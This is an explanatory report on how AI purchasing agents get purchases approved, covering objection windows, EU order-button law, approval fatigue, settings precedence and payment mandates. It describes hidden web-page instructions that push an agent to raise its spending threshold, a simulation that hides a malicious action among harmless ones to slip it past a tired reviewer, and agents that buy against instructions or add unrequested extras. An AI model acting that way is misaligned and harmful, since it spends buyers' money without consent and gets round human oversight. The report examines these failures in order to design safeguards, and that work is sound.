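Vague requests cause trouble in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed the command but not what it would do. Similarly, "Approve payment of $900" gives the amount but not what the money would buy.

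A "No" is also ambiguous, because the buyer may dislike the proposed flight or may have cancelled the trip. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. A purchasing agent could do this by offering "Buy", "Not this one" and "Stop looking".

### Expiry and price changes

The request should include an expiry time. If the airline holds the fare until 18:00, the request should expire at 18:00. If the seller doesn't hold the price, 24 hours is a reasonable maximum, because after that the buyer may be relying on outdated information. One reminder before the deadline is enough, since hourly reminders pressure the buyer into saying yes.

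The buyer's yes covers the purchase as the request described it. The agent should check the seller's terms again immediately before paying:

| Change since the buyer said yes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Lower total | Buy |
| Higher total, within a margin the buyer approved | Buy, and mention the increase |
| Higher total, beyond that margin | Ask again, with both prices |
| Different date, model, seller or return terms | Ask again, even at the same price |
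| Out of stock | Buy nothing, and tell the buyer |

The confirmation request should allow a small margin above the quoted price and show the maximum on the button, such as "Buy for up to $918" for a $900 fare. Without a margin, a one-dollar rise would trigger a second request, while a hidden margin of 10% would let the agent spend another $90 that the buyer never saw. The agent should not reveal the maximum to the seller, who might otherwise charge exactly that amount.

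### The EU order button

When a buyer places an order, Article 8(2) of the EU directive requires the seller to get the buyer's explicit acknowledgement of the obligation to pay. Without it, a buyer could tap "Buy" in the agent's app and still owe the seller nothing. An order button must be labelled only "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Directly before the order, the seller must also clearly show the main characteristics of the purchase, the total price, the contract's duration and any minimum term.

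The German Federal Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in its October 2025 judgment on brokers. According to Heuking, the court held that a contract without the acknowledgement is definitively invalid, not just provisionally invalid. A seller therefore probably cannot make an order of coffee pods valid just by asking the household to approve it afterwards.

It is unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement. If the law attributes the agent's click to the buyer, the buyer has acknowledged the obligation. But the button is meant to make a person notice that they are about to spend money, and that doesn't happen when software clicks it. The buyer could acknowledge during set-up that all the agent's orders will cost money, but Article 8(2) ties the acknowledgement to placing the order, and nobody knows the price during set-up.

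Busch explains that many agents will never encounter an order button because they order through APIs, which let programs exchange data directly, and that rules written for screens cannot be followed there. The duty to obtain an acknowledgement still seems to apply, because the directive mentions a button as only one way to place an order. Busch suggests that lawmakers may need to clarify that an agent can acknowledge the obligation to pay, and considers this one of the most urgent gaps in the law. Such a clarification would remove the main legal obstacle to using an objection window.

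Until lawmakers or courts decide, a supplier can reduce the risk. When a purchase needs confirmation, the agent's app can show the required details directly above a button that says "Order with obligation to pay" and send the seller a record of the tap. The seller remains responsible but has evidence that a human acknowledged the obligation.

For repeat orders, the household could confirm a single contract for regular deliveries. If that contract lets the household skip deliveries, the agent could announce each box and skip it if the household objects. Every box would then fall under a contract that a person had acknowledged. The directive does not apply to food and drink that a trader brings to the home on frequent and regular rounds, so an agent could use an objection window for a milk round without breaking the button rule. This exemption probably would not cover a parcel of pods delivered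 by courier.

### How an objection window runs

An objection procedure needs six steps:

1. The agent sends a notice with the same details as a confirmation request, plus the exact time at which it will order.
2. The agent checks that the notice has arrived. If it hasn't, the window does not start, and the agent tries another channel.
3. The buyer can stop the order with one tap on the notification, without logging in.
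4. The agent replies that it has stopped the order, so the buyer doesn't have to wonder.
5. When the window closes, the agent looks once more for a stop command and for changes in price, stock or terms. A change that would require a new request under confirmation requires a new notice here.
6. The agent places the order and sends a receipt with a link for cancelling or returning it.

If a stop command arrives a minute late, the agent should treat it as an instruction to cancel the order, because many sellers will not have packed it yet.

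The European Law Institute imagined a "brief time window" without specifying its length, but India's payment rules require at least 24 hours. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, with a chance to cancel or undo. A countdown of a few seconds works well for someone looking at the screen, but a purchasing agent mostly acts while its owner is doing something else.

### A notice at 22:40

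Suppose a buyer has asked the agent to look for a particular pair of running shoes. The agent finds them for $60 at a shop that accepts returns and that the buyer has used before. The price is below the threshold, so the agent gives the buyer two hours to object before it places the order.

- **22:15** The buyer goes to bed.
- **22:40** The agent sends the notice, and the phone receives it silently a minute later.
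- **00:40** The window closes and the agent orders the shoes.
- **07:00** The buyer gets up.
- **07:10** The buyer opens the notice and wants to stop the order, having bought shoes in town the day before.

The buyer is six and a half hours late. The table compares some remedies, assuming a 5% chance each hour that the buyer's size sells out.

| Rule | Agent orders at | Waking time to object | Chance the size is in stock |
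|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours from sending | 00:40 | None | 90% |
| Two hours from delivery to the phone | 00:41 | None | 90% |
| 12 hours from sending | 10:40 | 3 h 40 min | 54% |
| 24 hours from sending | 22:40 the next day | 15 h 15 min | 29% |
| Two hours, counting only 08:00 to 21:00 | 10:00 | 3 h | 56% |
| Two hours from opening the notice | 09:10 | 2 h 10 min | 58% |
| Confirmation if the notice is unopened after two hours | 07:10, if the buyer says yes | No deadline | 65% |

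Proof of delivery only helps when a notice fails to arrive, for example because the phone's battery is flat or the app has been deleted. It does not help this buyer, whose phone was on and received the notice at once.

Of the rules that give the buyer a say, falling back to confirmation gives the best chance of getting the shoes. It requires an extra tap, and if the buyer never opens the notice, the shoes never arrive. The agent may also ask unnecessarily when the buyer has read the notice on the lock screen without opening it, but that seems a minor nuisance compared with unwanted shoes.

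Counting only waking hours toward the objection window is simple, but they have to be the buyer's own waking hours. If the system assumed a daytime schedule, a nurse on night shifts would get the notice while asleep.

Delay matters much less for routine goods because the agent can order them before the household runs out. A sensible default is therefore a 24-hour objection window for refills, and a shorter window with the fallback to confirmation for anything that might sell out.

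Some offers end before a confirmation request or an objection window would normally close. If a pair of shoes costs $60 until midnight and $75 afterwards, a two-hour objection window that opens at 22:40 closes 40 minutes after the sale ends. The agent could shorten the window to get the discount, but sellers could then shorten any window by inventing a deadline. When an offer ends before the buyer has had a fair chance to object, the agent should ask for confirmation and let the offer lapse if nobody answers.

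### Whether silence can count as consent

EU consumer law limits when silence can count as consent. Under the EU directive, people who receive goods they never ordered do not agree to buy them by failing to respond, and a seller who obtains an extra payment through a pre-ticked box has to refund it. In Portugal, the consumer association DECO applies similar reasoning to automated contracts in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025). DECO complains that consumers are too often unaware that a contract exists, or that default settings may have misled them, and it asks for explicit consent.

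But a buyer may have agreed in advance that purchases will go through unless they object. Someone who tells a neighbour "get me milk every Friday unless I say otherwise" doesn't need to agree again each week. Rida (2025) makes the legal version of this argument in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* Consent always comes from a person, who gives the agent a mandate, and the agent generally binds that person only within the mandate's limits. For example, an entry in the EU's digital identity wallet might state that the agent may spend up to €100 on the buyer's behalf. On this view, the buyer consents when setting up the agent, and later silence means only that they haven't withdrawn that consent.

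This is a good answer when the buyer made the choice. It fails if the supplier made objection the default and the buyer never opened the settings, because the buyer's silence is then treated as consent to both the mandate and the purchase.

Research on defaults shows that silence is weak evidence of what people want. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its pension plan and instead enrolled them unless they opted out. The researchers reported in 2001 that 86% of employees hired under the new system participated, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. The plan was otherwise much the same, so the difference came mostly from what happened to people who did nothing.

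Automatic renewals are closer to purchasing agents. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment card records for ten subscription services. When a bank replaces a card, the customer often has to enter the new details to keep a subscription, and so has to decide whether it is still worth having. Cancellations jumped when cards were replaced. They estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

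Those subscribers had generally signed up themselves, so even people who chose a purchase in advance may no longer want it months later. An objection notice should work better than a silent renewal because it reminds the buyer before every purchase, although neither study tested such notices. The permission to buy without an answer should still expire, perhaps after a year, so that the buyer has to actively renew it.

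We also don't know whether most people would choose objection. Yan's participants preferred "ask" for deletions, messages and private data as well as for spending, and chose "allow" for only ten of 140 rules. They didn't have the option of notice with a chance to object, which might have been popular. A supplier can find out by asking during set-up, with no answer preselected: "For orders up to $75, should I ask you every time, or tell you first and buy unless you stop me?"

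### How many requests a household would get

The number of requests depends on how a household's orders are distributed by price. Suppose a household's agent places 260 orders a year, or five a week. Under the counting rule, 170 are above $15, 100 above $30, 40 above $75, 28 above $100 and eight above $250.

Another 16 orders of up to $100 need confirmation because they involve new sellers, non-refundable bookings or new medicines, which require it at any price. Four of these orders cost up to $15, four between $15 and $30, six between $30 and $75, and two between $75 and $100. The household has not turned on the exemption for large repeat orders.

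| Threshold | Confirmation requests a week | Objection notices a week |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| $15 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| $30 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| $75 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| $100 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| $250 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Raising the threshold from $30 to $75 saves the household about one confirmation request a week. Raising it further to $250 saves only about one more every two weeks, and lets much larger orders go through if no one objects.

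One purchase request a week should not tire anyone, but the same agent may also ask about emails, calendar entries and files. A person who has just approved 20 of those requests may approve the flight out of habit, so purchase requests should look different from the others. The agent could also combine the four notices into one weekly message, as long as the buyer can stop each order separately.

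### Evidence on approval fatigue

The best figures on real approvals come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running software, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because even a perfectly careful buyer would approve 95% to 98% of an agent's purchases if 2% to 5% of them were unwanted.

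In a more informative test by Anthropic, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers with long sessions may also have been less careful from the start. Even with these caveats, a drop that large is hard to dismiss.

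Hyrax adds that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through single prompts. Plans also contain more to disagree with, which may explain part of the gap. The finding is still a reason to show a buyer the whole trip, with flight, hotel and car together, before asking about each booking.

Yan's results fit the fatigue explanation less well. One group in the study judged every action, another wrote their own rules, and a third answered only when an AI model referred an action to them. In all three groups, the assistant tried to buy the travel insurance and the lounge pass, which nobody had asked for.

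| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved $12 insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved $25 lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The first group approved the fewest extras, though it should have approved the most if fewer prompts made people more careful. People who see only some of the actions may assume that the system has already weeded out the bad ones. Yan's study cannot establish the reason, and 18 quick decisions may be too few to tire anyone. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a threshold to improve the buyer's attention merely by reducing the number of requests.

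Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if reviewers get tired. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, called the capacity. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 35th request and only a 20% chance from the 65th onward. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by a coding agent, many deliberately hard to judge, and varied the share sent to the reviewer.

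| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted that curve to real people. The simulated reviewer also never rests, whereas a household that gets one request a week has time to recover.

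The simulation is more relevant to sudden bursts of requests. Turan hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it referred 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A dishonest seller who could make an agent send dozens of small requests might exploit a tired buyer in the same way. A daily limit on requests would prevent this, provided the agent postpones the remaining purchases instead of making them without asking.

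People who get too many requests may also switch them off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had allowed every action in advance, some because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar option that disables all prompts, which the company considers unsafe in most situations. A threshold of $0, which requires confirmation for every purchase, could therefore lead buyers to give the agent full autonomy. Before a buyer turns off requests, the agent should offer a higher threshold.

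The agent should not raise the threshold on its own after a run of approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure.

### Signs that a procedure is failing

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that reviewer fatigue can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails, so a supplier should look for it in its own records.

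| Sign | Likely fault | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all approvals come within a few seconds | Buyers don't read the requests | Send fewer requests, and put the unusual detail first |
| No objections at all | Notices don't reach buyers, or buyers ignore them | Check delivery, then ask for an occasional confirmation |
| Stop commands arrive after the order | The window is too short or runs at night | Lengthen or move the window |
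| Many requests lapse without an answer | Wrong channel, or too many requests | Ask the buyer how and when to reach them |
| Many returns | Buyers approve or overlook unwanted purchases | Find out which detail they missed |

Fast approvals are suspicious only when a buyer approves every purchase equally fast. Three seconds may be enough to review a familiar $80 grocery order, but a buyer who also approves a $900 flight in three seconds has almost certainly not checked the baggage rules.

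In a single household, it takes a long time to tell whether a lack of objections is unusual. In the cost model, with 2% of purchases unwanted, a buyer objects to about 1.4% of notices. At four notices a week, even an attentive buyer has a 5% chance of going a year without objecting. If the agent only reorders pods and 0.5% of the orders are unwanted, that chance is nearly 50%. But a supplier with 1,000 such households at the 2% rate should see almost 60 objections a week, so it would notice within days if its notices had stopped arriving.

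Returns also need a comparison, because people send back plenty of clothes they chose themselves. The supplier can compare the return rate for the agent's purchases with the rate for the buyer's own purchases of the same kind of product. It should also ask why an item came back, since "I didn't know I'd ordered this" almost certainly relates to the procedure, but "doesn't fit" may not.

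## Combining settings for one contract with settings for all purchases

A household that spends $120 a week at the supermarket may want a higher threshold for groceries than for everything else. It may also want to confirm every flight, however cheap, except for one trip when fares are changing hourly. To allow this, an agent needs a global setting for all purchases, category settings for particular kinds of purchase, and per-contract settings for a single purchase or task.

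Several of these settings can apply to the same order and require different procedures, so the designer needs a rule of precedence. Without one, the agent has to infer which procedure the buyer intended, and a language model's inference may change from one week to the next. As its summary describes it, the European Law Institute's Article 6 does not mention global or per-contract settings, so it does not supply such a rule.

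### The more specific setting or the stricter one

Suppose a buyer has chosen these settings:

- **All purchases:** objection up to $100, confirmation above that
- **Groceries:** objection up to $150, confirmation above that
- **Flights:** confirmation at any price

If the more specific setting takes precedence, the agent uses the narrowest setting that applies to the purchase and ignores the others. If the stricter setting takes precedence, the agent checks every setting that applies and asks for confirmation if any of them requires it.

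| Purchase | Global setting | Category setting | More specific wins | Stricter wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 grocery order | Confirmation | Objection | Objection | Confirmation |
| $60 flight | Objection | Confirmation | Confirmation | Confirmation |

The two rules differ only on the groceries, because they are the only purchase whose category setting is looser than the global one. If the stricter setting wins, the grocery setting has no effect. Up to $100, both settings let the purchase proceed unless the buyer objects. Between $100 and $150, the global setting prevails and the buyer must confirm, and above $150 both settings require confirmation. A buyer who raised the grocery amount and still had to confirm the shop every week would reasonably think the app was broken.

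The stricter rule does protect buyers from categories that are wrong or out of date. Supermarkets also sell televisions, and an agent that treated a $140 television as groceries would order it unless the buyer objected. A buyer may also forget an exception they made two years ago.

On balance, the more specific setting should win, because otherwise buyers can't make exceptions for purchases they trust the agent with. The stricter setting is the better choice in two situations:

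- **Equally specific settings.** A $140 package of a flight and a hotel fits both categories. If the buyer allows hotels on objection up to $150, the agent should still ask, because of the flight. A first order from an unfamiliar supermarket also needs confirmation, since it is both a grocery order and an order from a new seller.
- **Uncertain categories.** If the agent can't tell whether a purchase is groceries, it should use the global setting when that is stricter. The same applies to a $120 basket that contains $20 of fruit and a $100 blender.

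A per-contract setting is the most specific kind. If the buyer writes "book any flight to Lisbon under $200 without asking me", the agent can book a $180 flight even though flights normally need confirmation. "Without asking me" could mean either objection or full autonomy. The agent should assume objection, so the buyer at least gets a notice.

Spending caps should apply whichever rule the designer chooses, even to purchases the buyer confirms. OpenAI's business accounts limit AI use in this way. According to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, a user's limit and the workspace's spending cap apply independently, and raising the user's limit doesn't change the cap.

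### Defaults and changes

A new buyer should start with no category exceptions. The agent should ask the buyer to confirm every purchase until the buyer chooses between confirmation and objection. If the buyer chooses objection for small purchases, the agent can suggest the $75 default.

When a ChatGPT workspace tops up its AI credits automatically, leaving the monthly limit blank allows unlimited purchases, according to an OpenAI help page. Some people will assume that a blank field means zero, or that the supplier has set a sensible limit. A purchasing agent should therefore require a number or make the buyer select "No limit".

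Only the buyer should be able to loosen a setting, and only on a screen that the agent can't operate, because a web page could contain hidden instructions for the agent to raise the threshold to $500. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes an open standard (AP2) that Google announced in 2025, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Under AP2, the buyer therefore approves purchases and limits on a "trusted surface", which runs on ordinary code with no language model.

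Tightening a setting can be much easier than loosening one. If someone types "ask me about everything this week", the agent should obey at once, since a misunderstanding would only mean a few extra taps. Loosening a setting by mistake could cost hundreds of dollars, so the agent should first require a fingerprint and show an example of the effect, such as "Last month, four more orders would have gone ahead unless you objected."

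The extra step should stay small, because buyers who find it hard to loosen one setting will either put up with requests they don't want or switch off all of them. A fingerprint takes a second and keeps out a child or a thief with an unlocked phone. A one-day wait would also protect people pressured by a scammer or a countdown. It seems excessive for raising the grocery amount from $100 to $150, but makes more sense for raising a large cap.

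The supplier may want to raise its default as agents improve. It can do this for new customers, but existing customers should have to agree. Otherwise someone who chose objection up to $75 could end up with objection up to $150 by ignoring an email.

### Expiry and switching off

Settings that loosen control should expire, while stricter ones can stay until the buyer changes them. The permission to book any Lisbon flight under $200 should end when the agent books the trip or the buyer cancels it, so the agent can't reuse the permission next spring. The grocery exception could last a year. If the buyer doesn't renew it, the $120 order needs confirmation again.

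AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. An hour suits a search for shoes but would make a standing grocery order impossible, so the supplier has to choose an expiry that fits the task.

The buyer also needs a way to switch the agent off altogether. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, defines one class of agent as one that acts for the user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, according to *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026).

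An off switch should do four things:

1. Cancel every planned purchase whose objection window is still open, and withdraw all unanswered confirmation requests.
2. Stop the wallet from paying for anything the agent orders.
3. Delete the agent's unused mandates.
4. List the subscriptions and deliveries that will continue, because switching off the agent does not end contracts it has already made.

Blocking the wallet matters because deleting a mandate from the agent's memory may not remove every copy. AP2 asks agents to let users manage active mandates, but its specification doesn't cover managing them through a separate wallet. Switching the agent back on loosens the settings, so it should require a fingerprint.

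### Shared and family accounts

When two adults share an agent, either should be able to stop a purchase or tighten a setting, but loosening a setting should require the consent of whoever pays. One person, usually whoever asked for the purchase, can confirm it if it stays within the payer's limits.

Sending objection notices to both adults helps if both keep reading them. If each independently has an 80% chance of reading a notice in time, the chance that at least one does is 96%. But each may assume that the other is paying attention. If their individual chances fell to 50%, the combined chance would be 75%, which is lower than the 80% chance with one person who is clearly responsible. The household should therefore name one person to handle notices for each category, with the other able to step in.

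A teenager could have a personal limit within the family's cap, and the stricter limit would apply to each order. The teenager could lower the personal limit but not raise it.

When two adults in a household use separate agents, each agent may count only its own orders. If each agent has a cap of $300 a month, the household could spend $600. To enforce a shared cap, the household needs a system that tracks both agents' payments, such as a joint wallet or card.

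### Where a setting takes effect

A setting can be an instruction to the agent or a rule that the wallet, the seller or the bank enforces. The shopper may see the same "$100 limit" in each case, but the protection differs greatly.

OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" does not add an approval step, and that ChatGPT can use available credits automatically once the included allowance runs out. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's agent mode pauses for confirmation "when needed", which is looser than a rule that it must pause above a certain amount.

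Luitel describes how the same gap could affect a purchase. A buyer asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the buyer gave the agent access to the account weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy stays in the agent provider's systems, so the shop cannot enforce it.

| Where the check happens | What it can check | What it can miss |
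|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Anything the buyer can put into words | Misunderstandings, and hidden instructions on web pages |
| Wallet | Amount, seller, expiry, and total paid from the wallet | Items in the basket, unless the seller sends them |
| Seller's checkout | Items, price, terms, and any signed mandate | Orders at other shops |
| Bank or card network | Amount, payee, and total paid by card | Items in the basket, and payments by other means |

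A limit in the wallet or at the bank is firmer because the agent can't spend money that the wallet or bank doesn't release. Ordinary code compares the amount with the limit and returns the same result every time, whatever a web page has persuaded the agent to do. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, for example, restricts the payment token, a temporary substitute for the card details, to a maximum amount and an expiry time. If a buyer has approved up to $918 for a flight, a token with that maximum can't pay for a $950 fare.

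Checks that are harder to bypass are also less precise. A wallet may not detect that a $9.99 payment starts a 12-month plan, and a bank can't detect that a flight leaves on the wrong day. The supplier should therefore calculate the counted value and choose the procedure in its own software, outside the language model, and use the wallet as a second barrier. For instance, the wallet could require a fingerprint for any payment above the highest amount the buyer allows on objection ($150 in the example). The agent then couldn't pay for a $900 flight even if it skipped the confirmation request.

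The wallet could enforce an objection window too. It would send the notice itself and release the money only if the window closed without a stop command. India's banks already do something similar for recurring payments.

Cards are easier to control in this way than some digital currencies. When an agent pays by card with a restricted token, the card issuer checks the merchant, amount and expiry before money moves. On a public blockchain, only the currency's own program checks the payment, and it can check only the details the wallet has signed. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of authorising payments in stablecoins, digital currencies that usually track the dollar. It tested these methods against nine kinds of violation, such as paying too much, too late or to the wrong recipient.

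An unlimited approval, one of the 12, let whoever received it take more than the agreed amount and redirect the money. A buyer's $100 mandate would not prevent this, because the currency's program never receives it. The dominant method for agent payments in stablecoins enforced the amount, recipient and expiry, but it did not tie the payment to a particular order. Cancelling an authorisation worked only if the cancellation reached the blockchain before the payment did, which is another reason for short expiry times. The researchers' own design rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. It covers only single payments of an exact amount, so a monthly grocery budget would need an additional mechanism.

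### Mandates in Google's protocol

AP2 is the most detailed public attempt to carry a buyer's limits from the agent to the seller and the wallet. It uses a checkout mandate, which specifies to the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which specifies to the wallet provider, card network and payment processor what the agent may pay. A mandate is "closed" when it covers one finished basket and "open" when it contains limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found. Older descriptions use different names. PayPal, for instance, calls the approval of a finished basket a "cart mandate" and the advance permission an "intent mandate".

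If the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the seller signs it. The buyer sees the basket on the trusted surface and confirms the purchase by approving it, for example with a fingerprint. The resulting mandates are valid only for that basket.

If the buyer will be absent, the agent first repeats back its understanding of the request. The buyer then approves a set of limits, such as two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds tickets, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the seller to check the basket against the buyer's limits and the wallet provider to check the payment. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, even if they use AI elsewhere.

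The limits can include:

- a maximum amount per payment
- a total budget for repeated payments
- how often the agent may pay, and how many times
- permitted sellers, products and payment methods
- the earliest and latest payment dates

A household could use these settings to allow coffee pods at up to $15 a box, no more than once every two weeks, with a budget of $210. The maximum per payment is a cap, but it can also serve as a threshold. The agent buys with full autonomy below the maximum, and if it finds something more expensive, it can ask the buyer to approve the basket directly. AP2 is therefore closer to Busch's "circuit-breaker" than to the European Law Institute's objection procedure.

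The documentation describes notifying users as important even when the agent acts alone, but it sets no time between the notice and the purchase. A supplier could build an objection window on top of AP2 by scheduling the payment for a later date and notifying the buyer in the meantime. However, none of the standard limits lets the seller or wallet check that the buyer was notified and didn't object. Developers can define new limits, but a seller's system must reject any it doesn't recognise. It can then ask for the buyer's direct approval, so if the system doesn't support an objection limit, the buyer would be asked to confirm the purchase rather than be charged for an unwanted one.

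AP2 also lets the agent decide which setting takes precedence. The seller must check every limit in the mandates it receives, so the strictest of those limits applies. But the agent chooses which of the buyer's mandates to present, and the specification sets no rule for that choice. Suppose the buyer has signed one mandate for any purchase up to $100 and another for purchases from the usual supermarket up to $150. The agent can use the supermarket mandate for the $120 grocery order, as the buyer intended. It can also use the general mandate for the $60 flight, although the buyer wanted to confirm every flight.

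A mandate only grants permission, and AP2 has no standard limit for categories such as flights. The supplier could restrict the general mandate to a list of sellers that contains no airlines, or its own code could apply the precedence rule before it lets the agent sign anything. Otherwise, the agent can use whichever mandate is loosest. Each budget also belongs to a single mandate, so two mandates with budgets of $300 each allow $600 in total.

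Mixed units can also lead to wrong limits. The documentation defines the maximum per payment in cents, and one sample uses 20000 for $200, but another has 100.50 and the sample budget is 1000.00. A developer who entered cents where another system expected dollars would turn a $100 limit into $10,000.

A signature doesn't guarantee that the buyer understood what they signed. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2026), in *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce*, point out that AP2 does not specify what a person must see before approving an agent's action. They also cite tests in which hidden instructions manipulated an agent before anyone signed the mandate. If this happened, a seller who followed the mandate correctly would enforce the wrong limits.

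### Controls available in late 2026

Products available to consumers offer less choice than AP2. ChatGPT Wallet has in effect one global setting, under which the buyer must confirm every purchase, whatever its price. OpenAI's dots therefore need no rule for which purchase setting takes precedence. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the card network issues the payment token only after the buyer has approved the purchase.

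OpenAI expects to add advance approvals, and Steele quotes its promise of "enhanced safeguards" for them, including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation. Once users can set limits by category, OpenAI will need a rule for which setting takes precedence. A user's *Feature Request* on the company's forum already asks for a budget, a maximum price per item, permitted categories and approval settings, all of which could apply to the same gift.

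Visa is integrating its payment tools into OpenAI's agent system. Users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and decide when approval is needed, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The approval requirements could include a value threshold, depending on how the companies implement them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is developing common standards from Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework and AP2, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, an unofficial site about AP2.

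PayPal lets people shop and pay inside AI chats such as Perplexity. Its guide *How to shop with PayPal in AI chats* describes a checkout within the conversation, so the buyer is normally present when the payment happens. This is closer to confirmation than to objection.

| Product or scheme | Cap | Value threshold | Confirmation of every purchase | Objection window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Expected later | No | Yes | No |
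| Visa's tools for OpenAI's agents | Planned | Possible | Possible | Not announced |
| AP2, buyer present | Exact amount approved | No | Yes | No |
| AP2, buyer absent | Per payment and in total | Possible | No | No |
| Shopify's 2025 policy for agents | No | No | Yes | No |

Shopify's ban on purchases without a final human review comes from the seller's side and applies whatever the buyer has chosen. An objection window would break this rule if it expired without anyone looking at the order. But when Shopify published the ban, it was closer to an instruction than a barrier. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* (2025) describes such rules as not legally binding, and a Shopify engineer called the new text a comment for "curious humans" that changed no rules for bots.

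United Airlines, like Amazon, excludes outside agents. It announced in November that it would block them from booking tickets, and Steele reports that the restrictions also cover access through travel agencies and aggregators. A buyer who has set flights to "always confirm" may therefore never get a confirmation request for a United flight, and will have to book it without the agent.

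## Testing whether the rule fits buyers and whether agents follow it

Even carefully combined settings fail if they prompt the buyer about the wrong purchases or if the agent ignores them. Nobody appears to have published a test of the value-threshold rule itself, but two experiments from 2026 cover parts of it. Shimizu and colleagues compared what AI models buy with what people would let them buy, and Yan compared standing rules with case-by-case approval.

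### How models treat a price limit

Shimizu and colleagues built 270 shopping cases around concerns from real reviews of clothing and hotels. Each case has a shopper with a known concern, such as shoes that are too narrow, and a limit on what the agent may spend automatically. In the most favourable version, the product suits the shopper's taste, its description settles the concern, the price is normal and the shopper can return it. They then made the case less favourable, usually by changing one detail, such as making the sale final.

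With permissive instructions, price made no difference to the models' decisions until it passed the limit. At 120% of the limit, they bought in only 0.4% of cases, and even models that had bought every time below the limit stopped. Below the limit, price mattered more when the shopper asked the models to check whenever they were unsure. For clothing, they bought in 72% of cases when the price was 12% of the limit and in 49% when it was 90%.

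A model that stops at the limit does not necessarily ask the buyer, though. Without further guidance, the models asked for confirmation in 4% of cases, while people wanted them to ask in half. This was partly because the instructions told the models not to disturb the shopper unless it was truly necessary. Still, a model could easily treat a threshold as a spending cap, so a household with a $100 threshold might never be asked about its $120 grocery order. This is another reason to let ordinary code send the confirmation request.

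### What people want to be asked about

The 15 people who judged these cases chose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". Even in the most favourable cases, 26 of their 63 answers were "buy automatically", 33 were "confirm first" and 4 were "don't buy". Models with permissive instructions bought in 97% of such cases.

All of these prices were below the shopper's own limit, so an agent can obey the limit perfectly and still make purchases that people would rather confirm. An objection window might solve part of this problem. Participants did not have the option of receiving a notice and a chance to stop the order, and someone who answered "confirm first" for a $40 jumper might have been content with that option.

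People agreed much more about refunds than about price:

| What the researchers changed | Pairs of people who gave the same answer |
|---|---|
| No refund | 71% |
| Missing or conflicting product information | 56% |
| Low stock | 55% |
| Price, but still below the limit | 39% |
| Unexplained bargain from an unrated seller | 35% |
| Poor match with the shopper's taste | 34% |

If people had picked one of the three answers at random, two people would have given the same answer about a third of the time. By the researchers' formal measure, agreement on price was roughly at chance, but nearly everyone wanted to confirm non-refundable purchases. A supplier can reasonably require that confirmation from all buyers, but no single price threshold will suit most of them equally well.

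The models did badly under the most permissive instruction, buying 83% of the final-sale clothing and 90% of the non-refundable hotel rooms. They also bought 89% of the clothes that were a poor match for the shopper's taste. Code can check refund terms before a purchase, but it can't judge whether clothes suit the shopper's taste.

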